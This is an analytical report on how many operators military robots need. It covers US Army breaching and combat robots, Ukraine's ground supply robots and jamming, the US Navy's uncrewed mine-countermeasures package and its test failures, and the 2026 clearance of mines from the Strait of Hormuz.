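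A division attempting 15 lanes with two breaching robots in each, as at Yakima, needs 30 robots. If each robot has its own driver, the division also needs 30 drivers, plus more people for the smoke and the guns. If one person could control two robots during the approach but only one in the lane, the division would still need 30 drivers whenever all the lanes opened at once. It could use fewer drivers only by staggering the attacks, which would give the defenders time to concentrate on one lane after another.

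Applied Research Associates, an American manufacturer, claims that its planning software lets a single soldier command and supervise many kinds of robot in a breach (ARA). Independent figures on how many robots one soldier can supervise are scarce. *From manned breach to robotic maneuver*, by three Army Reserve officers (Mashack, An and Walz, 2026), describes a comparison between a crewed and a robotic breach that measured time, fuel and manpower, but it gives no results.

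In July 2026 the Army chose four companies, Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA and Overland AI, for its new Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability programme. The Army wants robots that soldiers can control from beyond their line of sight, and it plans to have a unit try them in early 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Army selects four companies for new autonomous breaching program* (2026). Engineers are also testing defences to protect their breaching robots from small attack drones, Roaten reports in *US Army to experiment with C-UAS for autonomous breaching vehicles*. If those defences also need an operator, the crew will have to grow.

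### The Robotic Combat Vehicle and its growing crew

The Army has better evidence on crew size from the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV), an armed robot meant to scout and fight ahead of crewed vehicles. In the summer of 2020, cavalry soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, tested four stand-ins built on the M113 chassis alongside four crewed Bradleys. Two modified Bradleys carried the operators, and two ordinary ones carried about six scouts, who got out to search buildings and cross ground that the vehicles couldn't handle, according to Breaking Defense (2020).

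Brigadier General Ross Coffman, quoted by Janes, said the Army was "blown away" by how well a map of the robots' positions worked. Software that picked out possible targets worked only while the robot stood still, and the gun mount wasn't steady enough on rough ground. Soldiers therefore have to either stop the robot to use the software, which makes it easier to hit, or keep it moving and find targets themselves in a shaking picture.

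The number of soldiers per robot rose with experience:

| Arrangement | Robots | Soldiers | Soldiers per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned simulation study | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Expected after tests in early 2024 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| After the test in July 2024 | 4 | 15, if each control vehicle still held five | 3.75 |

Inside Defense's *Army to test Robotic Combat Vehicle control system* describes the study in the first row, which assumed one soldier to drive the control vehicle and one for each robot. The other two rows come from Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024). By 2024 the Army expected each robot to need a team of two, plus a driver for each control vehicle. Then a cavalry unit tried to run four robots from two control vehicles on reconnaissance and security missions, and found it needed a third control vehicle. The Army didn't say how many soldiers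 sat in each vehicle, so the total of 15 is an estimate.

The RCV would need 3.75 soldiers per robot, almost as many as the four who crew an American M1 tank, although it would keep them out of the most exposed vehicle. Because they drive by remote control, these soldiers also have to stay near the front, where the enemy can still reach them.

The Army had hoped to bring robotic combat vehicles into service as early as 2028, according to MilitarySpot's *Soldiers stress test the robotic combat vehicles*. Bidochko (2026) writes in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that the programme stalled over cost or survivability. By July 2026 the Army had restarted the programme in a new form, and its leaders were giving priority to robots for breaching, supply and long-range fire.

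### Ukraine's supply robots

In October 2021, the U.S. Army tested robotic supply near a simulated front at Yuma, Arizona. A small leader-follower convoy brought a spare tank part to a tracked Marine Corps robot. Soldiers told the robot where to go, and it carried the part about two miles to the tank (Thompson, 2021, *Utilizing semi-autonomous resupply to mitigate risks to Soldiers on the battlefield*). Ukraine now uses robots for this kind of supply run thousands of times a month.

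Ukrainian trucks can still reach distribution points in the rear. From there, supplies used to go forward in pickups, then on motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally on soldiers' backs. Russian drones have made that last stretch extremely dangerous. They can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026).

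The number of missions has grown quickly:

| Month | Ground-robot missions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,931 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 |
| April 2026 | 11,028 |
| August 2026 | 25,143 |
| October 2026 | 31,398 |

The first figure comes from Kabachynskyi (2026), in *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month*. Those for January to August come from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026), and the last from Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Units earn points to spend on equipment for each successful mission they record, so some of the growth may come from better record-keeping. But better record-keeping alone wouldn't explain why the number of units using ground robots nearly doubled between January and May, from 117 to 230.

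Almost all of the work is transport. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, about 95% of the robots' tasks are supply or evacuation, and only 2% are combat. Their monthly load rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. Combat missions get far more attention. For example, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an attack by 28 armed robots that Russian drones defeated.

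Practice varies a lot between units. The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and dead. Yet robots account for at most 0.3% of all medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). The two figures may cover different stages of evacuation, but the gap is too wide to treat the brigade as typical. Robots also handle up to 90% of deliveries in one regiment, but that regiment is specialised, and the ministry has not yet reached its goal of 100% for the whole front.

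Ukrainian soldiers also use ground robots to lay and clear mines. The ministry's monthly figures cover only supply and evacuation, not mine clearance. A clearing robot has to drive at mines that a supply robot can drive around.

### Losses

A Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him were destroyed, and the seventh brought him back after a 64-kilometre journey. Bidochko argues that losing six robots was reasonable compared with repeatedly sending rescue teams over the same ground.

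Nobody has published a reliable loss rate for the whole front. Maksym Vasylchenko, head of the robot manufacturer Tencore, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day, or 730 to 1,825 a year. Ukraine planned to build more than 20,000 ground robots in 2026, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine becomes world leader in unmanned ground vehicles* (2026). That would replace losses at that rate in only about 11 to 27 brigades. More than 200 units use robots, so the average unit must lose far fewer. Tencore sells replacements, so it could benefit from a high estimate, but high losses could also put buyers off its robots.

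One Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions the robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. At that rate, if attempts are independent, a unit needs an average of five to make one delivery. Not every failure destroys the robot, but every attempt takes an operator's time. The official mission counts include only successes, so they leave out most of this effort.

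Claims about the other side's losses are even less certain. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff's separate count for the whole war since 2022 was only 3,213 on 23 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The larger number may include robots that were only damaged or that were counted twice.

### One robot, one driver

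Ukraine has thousands of robots but generally needs another operator for each additional one it runs. RAND likewise describes the robots as mostly remote-controlled, so they don't greatly reduce the number of people an army needs. The head of Ark Robotics, a manufacturer, estimates that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. The estimate depends on what "truly" means, but it is consistent with the other accounts.

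One unit drove a single robot for 88.5 hours over 18 trips in a month, or nearly five hours per trip. If October's 31,398 missions took as long on average, about 200 robots would have been moving at any given moment. With one driver per robot and eight-hour shifts, that would have required more than 600 drivers, plus people to load, repair and recover the robots.

The controls are simple, but operators also need skill to judge, from a camera near the ground, whether a robot can cross mud or climb out of a crater. The finance director of Ukrainian Unmanned Systems, which makes ground robots, says that ground-robot operators have nothing comparable to the simulators that aerial drone pilots can train on (Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*).

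Robots still keep people much farther from danger. A driver several kilometres away survives when the robot is hit, and a supply team no longer has to walk to the front. Using a 2024 model, the Ukrainian General Staff estimated that systematic use of ground robots could cut casualties in the units they support by up to 30%. The estimate is for a war with fixed front lines and repeated supply runs, and an army on the move might gain less.

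### How jamming breaks remote control

A radio receiver has to pick out its own signal from everything else on the same frequency. A jammer transmits noise on that frequency to drown the signal out. Since radio signals weaken with distance, the robot's position matters as much as the jammer's power. In open air, with similar antennas, the strength of the jamming compared with the operator's signal is roughly:

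J/S = (Pⱼ/Pₒ) × (dₒ/dⱼ)²

Pⱼ and Pₒ are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and dⱼ and dₒ are their distances from the robot. If the two have equal power and the robot is ten kilometres from its operator and two from the jammer, the jamming is (10/2)², or 25, times as strong as the operator's signal. This ratio rises as the robot drives towards the enemy. If a drone one kilometre from the robot relays the signal at the same power, the ratio falls to (1/2)², or a quarter, but the enemy can shoot the drone down. Real radios can resist some jamming, for example by switching frequencies, so the formula doesn't predict exactly when a link will fail.

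Distance has become a problem in itself. Many early Ukrainian robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes now stretch 15 to 20 kilometres through the danger zone. Crews switch between several kinds of link, each with its own weakness:

- **Radio** is vulnerable to jamming, and hills, buildings and woods block it. A robot's antenna is close to the ground, so even a low ridge can cut it off.
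- **Satellite links** through Starlink reach over the horizon, but often can't carry continuous video from a combat robot. Since mid-2026 Russia has also used special jammers against the frequencies that Starlink terminals need.
- **Fibre-optic cable** can't be jammed, but it limits how far the robot can go, and an explosion or rough ground can cut it.

If the operator loses video for even five seconds, a robot moving at 15 kilometres per hour, about the top speed of these robots, travels 21 metres while the operator can't see where it is going. If the robot stops instead, as the Army's convoy trucks do when they lose their leader, drones can easily hit it, and a recovery team would have to go to the same place to fetch it.

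Moving slowly helps the driver but gives the enemy more time to attack the robot. In March 2026 a robot near Pokrovsk drove about 12 kilometres out and 12 back to collect a casualty, on a route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. The trip took 12 hours, an average of about two kilometres per hour. The robot was hit by a drone on the way and lost contact for a while, but the casualty survived.

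### Why autonomy doesn't free the operator

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to automate driving. A remote-controlled robot needs a steady stream of pictures and commands, whereas one that can follow a stored route needs only an occasional short message and can carry on or turn back by itself if the link fails. Ukrainian developers are therefore working on navigation without satellites, spotting hazards, and what a robot should do when it loses contact.

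Battlefield terrain makes autonomous driving difficult. Shelling can put a crater in a road that was clear the day before, and a robot may first encounter its most difficult terrain in combat. Software that can recognise such terrain needs a lot of computing power. An army can put the computer in the robot, which makes each loss more expensive, or keep it elsewhere and send the results by radio, which makes the robot depend again on the link that autonomy was supposed to replace.

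Some decisions are also hard to leave to software. An object on the track may be a mine or a piece of scrap. A person ahead may be an attacker, a casualty or someone surrendering, as three Russian soldiers did to a Ukrainian ground robot near Lyman in January 2026. An operator needs a clear picture to judge such cases, but jamming is most likely to cut it off close to the enemy, where these cases are most common.

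If better software let ground robots run alone for as long as the search boats in the earlier example, one operator could handle ten of them in a safe area. But if drones may attack at any moment and the crew has to watch the picture continuously to react in time, neglect time falls to almost zero. The fan-out formula then gives about one robot per operator, however well the robots steer.

In November 2026 Ukrainian soldiers reported that their robot had driven almost 20 kilometres without anyone steering. They had scanned the route beforehand with a laser to build a three-dimensional map, and the robot's cameras and sensors helped it navigate and detect obstacles. According to *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026), this left the crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones. The crew was still supervising only one robot. The unit called the mission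 a world first, but that claim rests on its own account.

The map also makes the robot dependent on a route that somebody has scanned and that hasn't changed much since. That suits supply runs, which go to the same positions repeatedly, but the enemy can learn the route. An observer told Euromaidan Press that he had seen crews send robots along the same supply route for half a year, leaving them exposed to Russian drones. A crew that changes its route to avoid an ambush has to scan the new one or go back to driving by hand.

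## The US Navy's uncrewed mine-clearance system

The US Navy's mine-clearing boat doesn't need a person to steer it constantly, unlike most of Ukraine's supply robots, because following a planned track in open water is much easier to automate than driving through mud and craters. It still needs a ship to carry it, a crane to launch it, people to examine its sonar record and a helicopter to destroy what it finds. The Navy has been developing this kind of system since 1993, and public test reports describe its failures in much more detail than those of the Army's driverless trucks.

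The Navy calls the equipment its mine countermeasures mission package. It travels aboard the Littoral Combat Ship (LCS), a small warship for coastal waters. The LCS comes in two designs, and the package goes only on the Independence design, an aluminium ship with three hulls. Navy Times' *US Navy declares its mine countermeasures suite ready for operations* (2023) lists four main systems:

| System | Carried or towed by | Job |
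|---|---|---|
| Airborne Laser Mine Detection System | Helicopter | Finds mines near the surface |
| AQS-20C sonar | Uncrewed boat | Finds and classifies moored mines and mines on the seabed |
| Airborne Mine Neutralization System | Helicopter | Destroys mines one at a time |
| Unmanned Influence Sweep System | Uncrewed boat | Sets mines off by imitating a ship |

### From launch to a destroyed mine

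The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), describes the work of the boat's operators in *AN/AQS-20X Minehunting Sonar and Tow Vehicle (all variants)*. Combined with other accounts, this gives roughly the following sequence for a mine on the seabed:

1. **Prepare.** Sailors do about four hours of maintenance, then spend about 90 minutes calibrating the boat's satellite navigation and sonar.
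2. **Launch.** The crew moves the boat through the mission bay, a large open space inside the ship, and a crane lowers it into the water.
3. **Search.** The boat follows its planned tracks. A boat operator watches its radar and cameras from a distance and redirects it if something is in the way. A payload operator monitors the sonar.
4. **Analyse.** The crew recovers the boat. Operators then go through the recorded sonar data, looking for objects that could be mines and plotting their positions.
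5. **Identify.** The boat returns to a suspicious object with an optical sensor. Operators study the images after it comes back again.
6. **Destroy.** A helicopter crew flies to the object and sends down a small underwater vehicle with an explosive charge, which it controls through a fibre-optic cable.

Clearing a single mine can therefore take two boat missions and a flight. The two boat missions need 11 hours of preparation in total, based on the times in step 1.

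The boat acts by itself only in step 3 and while it travels to an object in step 5. Operators must find the object in the sonar record before a helicopter crew can attack it, so destroying it requires human involvement.

Sweeping skips most of these steps. The same boat tows a noise-making device and an electrified cable that creates a magnetic field. The noise and the field imitate those of a ship, so a mine that reacts to either one explodes. The boat operator still watches for other vessels.

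### The people aboard

The boat and its payload each have an operator role. If a different person fills each role, the Navy has two operators for one vehicle, whereas the fan-out formula is meant to help one operator supervise several. Other people maintain the boat, work the crane, analyse the sonar record and fly the helicopter.

In August 2022 sailors aboard USS Cincinnati ran two of the boats at once for the first time, one towing the sonar and the other the sweep gear. They also demonstrated control of two boats together with a Knifefish, a small uncrewed submersible that hunts for mines. This doubled the number of boats per ship, but the number per operator stayed the same if each boat kept its own pair of operators.

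The Littoral Combat Ship (LCS) may not reduce the number of people needed. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2016 report, it has accommodation for up to 98 people, including the ship's own crew, the mine-clearance team and the helicopter detachment. The crewed Avenger-class minesweepers that the mine-clearance package replaces carried 84. This comparison is rough because the LCS figure counts bunks rather than crew. The main benefit of the new system is that its people stay outside the minefield.

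### The Remote Minehunting System

The Navy's first vehicle for this job was the Remote Multi-Mission Vehicle, a diesel-powered craft that ran mostly under the surface and towed an earlier version of the same sonar. Together they made up the Remote Minehunting System. In 2007 the Navy stopped an operational test after the system missed its reliability requirements. In 2010 the programme breached a legal limit on cost growth, which triggered a formal review.

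The vehicle's reliability then became a matter of dispute. The Navy measured it as the average number of operating hours between failures serious enough to stop a mission, and the requirement was 75 hours, according to Defense News' *Official minehunting system shows no improvement* (2015). The Navy and DOT&E looked at much the same tests and came to very different figures:

| Version of the vehicle | Navy's estimate | DOT&E's estimate |
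|---|---|---|
| 4.0, around 2010 | 44.4 hours | 21.8 hours |
| 4.2, in 2013 | 192.5 hours | 31.3 hours |
| 6.0, in 2015 | 39 hours | 22.7 hours |

DOT&E explained part of the gap in its fiscal 2015 report. The Navy had counted the hours that people spent analysing sonar data while the vehicle was out of the water, and had left out several critical failures. By 2015 the Navy's own estimate was lower than its first, despite years of work on reliability.

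The decisive test ran from April to August 2015 aboard USS Independence, with four vehicles. The system operated for 265.7 hours and had 17 serious failures, or one every 15.6 hours. If failures occur at random, the chance of completing a mission of *t* hours with an average of *M* hours between failures is:

P = e^(−t/M)

This gives a 41% chance of finishing a 14-hour mission, about the length of one trip by the vehicle. A system that met the 75-hour requirement would have finished 83% of such missions.

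The ship launched vehicles 24 times and recovered them 18 times. A support vessel had to tow the vehicle to port the other six times. Only 15 of the 24 launches produced even part of the expected data. Together, the four vehicles averaged five hours of minehunting a week, less than a tenth of what the Navy's plans assumed for one ship. At that pace, searching the area planned for one ship would have taken all the vehicles the Navy meant to buy for 24 ships. One vehicle still seemed to be working at the end, but inspectors then found that its sonar cable did not work.

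The ship caused some of the lost time. Engine and waterjet failures stopped it from launching or recovering vehicles on 15 days. When the machine that carries vehicles around the mission bay broke down, the crew waited four days for a technician from Australia.

### Why the radio mattered

The vehicle had two radio links to the ship, one that needed a line of sight and one that reached over the horizon. The crew often had trouble making contact on either link, and sometimes lost contact during a mission and had to end it early.

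Even when both links worked, they allowed different kinds of mission. DOT&E reported in fiscal 2014 that the vehicle could search by itself beyond the horizon, but could return to a seabed object and identify it only within range of the line-of-sight radio. Identification depended on this better link probably because it involved sending pictures to a person, whereas the software could follow a track with little help.

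This limited the system's range. In a long shipping channel, the ship would have had to follow its vehicle into the mined area, so the Navy would first have had to clear a series of safe boxes for the ship, adding to the work the system was supposed to speed up. The problem became serious only after 2011, when the Navy stopped using helicopters to tow the sonar. Until then, a helicopter could have identified the distant objects.

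In early 2016, after an independent review, the Navy cancelled the system. Officials said that it had performed well when it was available, according to Defense Daily's *Lockheed's Remote Minehunting System Cancelled*. However, it provided only an hour and a quarter of minehunting per vehicle per week. The Navy also concluded that tests run from shore had made the vehicle seem more mature than it was. Many of the problems involved the ship's crane, wake and breakdowns, which launching from a dock avoids.

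### The present boat and the 29% figure

The Navy was already developing an uncrewed boat for minesweeping and decided to have the same boat tow the sonar. Textron built the first four for testing. Bollinger Shipyards won the production contract for up to 24 boats in 2022.

Tests of the sweep system also began on land, with sailors operating it from a shore site in November 2019. In October 2020 the Navy tried to practise launching and recovering it from an LCS, but problems with the ship's crane prevented most of this. The main test took place off southern California in May and June 2021. The boat set off the simulated mines, but the Navy completed only about half of the planned runs in shallow water, partly because of maintenance problems and partly because there weren't enough targets. DOT&E also reported gaps in the boat's maintenance instructions.

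DOT&E's *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)* gave the result in its fiscal 2022 edition. The system was "not operationally suitable", and its operational availability from an LCS was 0.29. Operational availability is the share of time that a system is fit to use when somebody wants it:

A = time working / (time working + time not working)

An availability of 0.29 means that for every hour the system was ready, it was out of action for almost two and a half.

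Even with a spare boat, an LCS would have no working boat about half the time, if each boat works 29% of the time and they break down independently. Having at least one ready 90% of the time would take seven boats. Boats on the same ship also share a crane, so their failures aren't independent. A transport company can leave a faulty truck behind and use the rest, but an LCS with a broken crane can't launch any boats.

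The finding concerns reliability rather than the gear's ability to sweep mines. DOT&E found that the system worked as designed against a limited set of simulated mines, though the performance figures are secret. Testers had not checked whether the magnetic cable could survive a nearby explosion, a significant omission because the equipment is meant to set off mines.

### The Navy's reply

The Navy accepted the finding but said it was out of date. In Defense Daily (2023), Rear Admiral Casey Moton, who ran the Navy's programmes for uncrewed and small combatant vessels, called the report a "fair look" at the 2021 test. He said the Navy had examined and fixed all the faults, most of which came from the boat's design. The August 2022 test aboard USS Cincinnati, he said, showed "a marked improvement" and no significant recurrence of the old faults. The Navy built the same fixes into the production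 boats.

In the August 2022 test, the boat spent 230 hours hunting mines over 33 missions, and helicopters flew another 12 missions. DOT&E agreed that the testing was sufficient to show that one ship could coordinate the main systems. But Moton gave no new availability figure to compare with the earlier 29%, and a boat could improve markedly on that and still be unavailable half the time.

The Navy declared the whole package ready for initial use in May 2023 and put the first one aboard USS Canberra in April 2024, according to NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Announces First Mine Countermeasures Mission Package Embarked on USS Canberra* (2024). It has run no further operational tests of the package. In fiscal 2024 it removed the Knifefish, the submersible that sailors had controlled alongside two boats.

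### What the testers concluded in 2025

DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* for fiscal 2025 reaches a different conclusion about each part of the question:

- **The sweep system** "remains not operationally suitable". This repeats the June 2022 assessment, so it doesn't settle whether the Navy's fixes worked.
- **The package as a whole** is of undetermined effectiveness. The missing data concern the two helicopter systems, which the Navy put into service in 2016 without a full operational test. The Navy has since supplied records of their use in the fleet, but too few to judge them by.
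- **Resistance to cyberattack** is also undetermined. The Navy put off a full test in fiscal 2024 because no ship was available, and DOT&E reported that the money for it then expired. A Navy team of simulated attackers did test the equipment aboard USS Canberra, but the test was too limited to support a conclusion.

The Navy has told DOT&E that it doesn't intend to do the missing tests of the helicopter systems or of resistance to cyberattack. DOT&E asked the Navy to either update the test plan or state officially that it was giving up testing.

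The package's effectiveness is undetermined, so it may work well, but the last public assessment of the helicopter neutraliser was poor. In 2016 DOT&E reported that the neutraliser couldn't destroy most of the mines in the Navy's threat scenarios, and in earlier tests its fibre-optic cable often broke during an attack. If that is still the case, the boat could find mines that the package has no good way of destroying.

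In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy nevertheless certified that the LCS with this package, together with separate teams of mine-clearance specialists, could replace the Avenger minesweepers and the large minesweeping helicopters in the Middle East. The four Avengers based in Bahrain, each more than 30 years old, left service that year. The ships Canberra, Santa Barbara and Tulsa, which carry the new package, replaced them. Four Avengers remain in Japan.

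### Staying within sight of the boat

An Avenger's fibreglass-covered wooden hull lets it work inside a minefield, but an LCS has to stay outside and send its boat in. According to Military Times (2026), the ship must keep a line of sight to the boat, which limits how far into the minefield the boat can go.

The curve of the Earth sets an upper limit on the distance. For a radio that needs a line of sight, the range in kilometres is about:

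d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas above the water in metres. Suppose the ship's antenna is at 25 metres and the boat's is at four. The range is then 4.12 × (5 + 2), or just under 29 kilometres, which is about 15.6 nautical miles. Raising the ship's antenna to 36 metres would add only about four kilometres. Waves, weather and interference make the real range shorter.

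With these antennas, a ship could cover a mined channel ten miles long from one end. In a channel 40 miles long, ships working from both ends would leave nearly nine miles in the middle that no boat could search under their control. To reach the middle, a ship would have to enter an area the boats had already searched, and its crew would have to trust that it was clear. The Navy is working on longer communications range, but the current boat still has this problem, though less severely than its predecessor did.

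### The work before each mission

The boat's 33 missions in August 2022 averaged about seven hours of minehunting. If each also needed five and a half hours of preparation, the boat spent at most 56% of the total time per mission searching. Including the time to launch, recover, refuel and repair it would lower that share.

The fan-out formula can be applied to the deck team as well as to the operator. Preparation is the team's interaction time, and the mission is the time the team can leave the boat alone:

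FO = 7/5.5 + 1 = 2.3

One team could therefore keep only two boats running, however good the navigation software became. A third boat would need more sailors on deck, even if one operator could easily watch all three. The same team could handle more boats if missions were longer or the boats needed less maintenance.

In practice, some crews have apparently shortened their missions so that they lose less data if the sonar fails. Hunterbrook's *Demining Hormuz* claims that the sonar failed to record anything on several missions and that crews found out only when they analysed the data. Hunterbrook has links to an investment fund, so its claims deserve some caution, but DOT&E also recorded software failures in the sonar and asked the Navy to correct them.

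Shortening missions reduces the share of time spent searching because the preparation takes just as long. Cutting a seven-hour mission in half lowers that share from 56% to 39%. A better solution would be an alarm that immediately alerted the payload operator when the sonar wasn't recording.

Hunterbrook also describes an exercise off San Diego in which a boat from USS Tulsa ran away near Mexican waters and the ship couldn't recover it. A boat that stops responding is a bigger problem than a truck stalled on a road, because it may keep moving or drift into another country's waters.

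### Parts with no backup

Ethan Connell, a researcher at George Mason University's Taiwan Security Monitor, told Military Times that the failure of any of three parts could stop the system: the crane that puts the boats into the water, the lift that moves underwater vehicles between the mission bay and the hangar, or the tow hook on the boat. Naval News' *Unproven Littoral Combat Ships are replacing retired MCM ships in Bahrain* reports that a failure of the frame that lowers the boats could also stop it.

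Connell's claim that any one failure would stop the whole package is slightly overstated, since helicopters can fly without the crane. But they can't tow the sonar or the sweep gear, so without the crane the ship can't search deeper water or sweep mines.

Connell doubts that sailors could repair these parts without the manufacturer's help, and the test record supports him. Both the old vehicle and the sweep system needed outside specialists for repairs that their crews lacked the instructions, parts or training to do. A technician can reach a ship off California within a day or two, but a ship in a war may have to leave the area to meet one. The boat's low crew requirement is of little use while the boat is in port.

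### False alarms and missed mines

According to Connell, the package missed some mines and falsely reported others in clear water off California. He expects worse results in murkier water such as the Strait of Hormuz.

The two errors are hard to reduce together. In 2014 DOT&E found that the helicopter's laser and an earlier version of the sonar both labelled many harmless objects as mine-like. Someone has to investigate each of these objects and may use up a neutraliser on it. The Navy responded by searching the same area several times and keeping only the objects that repeatedly looked suspicious.

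In a hypothetical example, an area contains ten mines and 100 harmless objects. On each pass, the sonar flags 90% of the mines and 30% of the harmless objects, and its errors on one pass don't affect its errors on the next.

| Rule | Mines on the list | Harmless objects on the list | Total to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged on one pass | 9 | 30 | 39 |
| Flagged on both of two passes | 8.1 | 9 | 17.1 |

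The second pass spares the crew 22 investigations, but it doubles the search time and misses about one more mine. DOT&E said tests of the actual sonar hadn't yet shown whether the Navy could cut false alarms without also dismissing real mines. The current sonar is a later version, so those results don't measure its accuracy, but the trade-off applies to any sensor that makes mistakes.

Mines that the sonar has detected can also go unreported. In the tests of late 2014, operators used one program to analyse the sonar record and another to manage the list of contacts, and some correctly detected mines were never reported to the helicopter crew. The operators couldn't complete a realistic clearance without help from testers who knew where the mines were. Adding more boats would make this kind of error more likely, because the same people would have longer lists to pass on.

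### What former minesweeper officers think

In March 2026, as Iran was reportedly laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz, Military Times asked retired captains who had served on minesweepers whether the new package could clear the mines.

Sam Howard, who commanded the minesweeper USS Raven, accepted that the package protects sailors by keeping them out of the minefield, but said it lacked the endurance of crewed ships and that its automation wasn't yet as effective as they were. Anthony Cowden, a self-described pessimist who spent a year assigned to a minesweeper, pointed out that a system can pass the Navy's test for initial use and still sweep only a tenth as well as the old one. The figure was hypothetical, but his reasoning is sound, because declaring equipment ready for use doesn't show how it compares with what it replaces.

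Mike Sparks, who commanded USS Dextrous in the Persian Gulf in the early 2000s, once criticized the package. He changed his mind as the technology improved, and now expects the package to succeed. He said people had also doubted his ship, but his crew ended up using its equipment in the rivers of Iraq, where nobody had intended it to work.

Sparks's experience is a good reason not to reject a system because of its early tests. But his crew could adapt because they were on site with equipment they knew how to use. An LCS crew works at a distance, through machinery it often can't repair, so it may be less able to improvise. The new package had also never been in combat, whereas the Avengers cleared more than 1,000 mines off Kuwait during the Gulf War, according to Military Times.

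Captain Scott Hattaway, who heads the Navy's mine countermeasures technical division, took a position somewhere between the two camps. In Naval News' *Update on the U.S. Navy's Littoral Combat Ship Mine Countermeasures Mission Package*, he described the Navy as "first out of the gate" but said he wasn't claiming it had got everything right.

### Replacing the helicopter

The package's least automated step is the last one, in which a crewed helicopter has to hover near a suspected mine. The Navy wants the boat to do this job instead, using the planned Barracuda mine-destroying payload, with an operator still directing the explosion. Barracuda should also reach mines near the surface, which the helicopter's neutraliser couldn't reach in 2016, even though the helicopter's laser was there to find them.

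In 2016 the Navy expected to begin testing Barracuda in fiscal 2022, but it was still in development in fiscal 2025. If it works, a boat could find and destroy a mine without a flight, and nobody would have to go near the mine. The number of boats per operator might not rise much, though. An operator needs a good picture to confirm each target, so the boat would probably have to stay within line of sight for the attack even if it could search farther out. If two boats each found a mine at the same time, one would also have to wait unless the ship had a second operator ready.

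## Clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The US Navy had to clear mines in wartime before Barracuda was ready. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by blocking most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The strait, which lies between Iran and Oman, had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. American forces spent more than four months clearing the main shipping lanes. Uncrewed boats and submersibles searched the seabed, but divers might still have to approach a mine and attach a charge to it. Most public information about these methods comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, and most claims about the results come from governments at war with each other.

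### From the first reports of mines to the August announcement

Iran reportedly began laying mines in the second week of March (Ceder, 2026, *The US has several options to counter Iranian mines*). On 13 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said there was "no clear evidence" of any. Sources familiar with US intelligence assessments told CNN that Iran had laid a few dozen, Naval Technology reported. *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says* (Slayton, 2026) dates the mining to early April. Iran may have laid mines more than once, or the first reports may have been premature.

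On 9 April Iran warned ships about mines and advised them to take another route. Two days later US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American forces in the Middle East, announced that two destroyers had passed through the strait. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Start Mine Clearance Mission in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) described the passage as "setting conditions" for clearing mines and said underwater drones would join in the coming days. Shephard Media's *Hormuz mines reopen the MCM capability question* (2026) points out that CENTCOM didn't say how long the work would take or how much equipment it would need.

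Forecasts of how long clearance would take ranged from weeks to months. Bryan Clark, a retired naval officer at the Hudson Institute think tank, thought it could take two or three weeks (Defense News, *How the US military could clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz*). Dee (2026) reported in *UDT 2026* that war games had suggested uncrewed systems could do the job in weeks if nobody interfered with them. The Pentagon reportedly told Congress that it could take six months (New York Post, reproduced by Awesome Capital, 2026).

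The Navy first directed ships away from the traffic separation scheme, the pair of lanes they normally use to keep vessels going in opposite directions apart. On 4 May it warned that these lanes were "extremely hazardous" because it hadn't fully surveyed the mines there. It told ships to use a route further south, in Omani waters (Ceder, 2026, *Pentagon assures safe passage through Strait of Hormuz despite presence of mines*).

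President Trump announced on 25 August that all mines in the strait's international waters were gone. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, then said in a video that his forces had cleared the normal lanes. He credits divers, Navy SEALs and aircraft in Grabien's transcript, *Adm. Brad Cooper Announces that the U.S. Forces Have Cleared an International*, but doesn't mention uncrewed boats or submersibles. Trump's announcement came 136 days after the operation began, so the Pentagon's forecast was closer than Clark's.

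### What the machines did and what the divers did

*How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) summarises a Financial Times account of the uncrewed vehicles from early September. Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar. When they detected a suspected mine, a small team could go out in an inflatable boat, and a diver could swim to the object and attach an explosive charge. Robotic submersibles could also destroy mines. The teams worked mostly at night, and there were no reported American casualties.

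One of the search vehicles was the Common Uncrewed Surface Vessel, according to Newsit's *Financial Times*. The Navy developed its mine-clearing boat from this Textron design. The underwater vehicles are harder to identify. Iranian media claimed in September that Iran had captured two American underwater vehicles in the strait, a REMUS 600 and a Dive-LD, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify*. The claim is plausible because the Navy owns nearly 90 vehicles based on the REMUS 600, but even if true, it wouldn't show that either vehicle was hunting mines.

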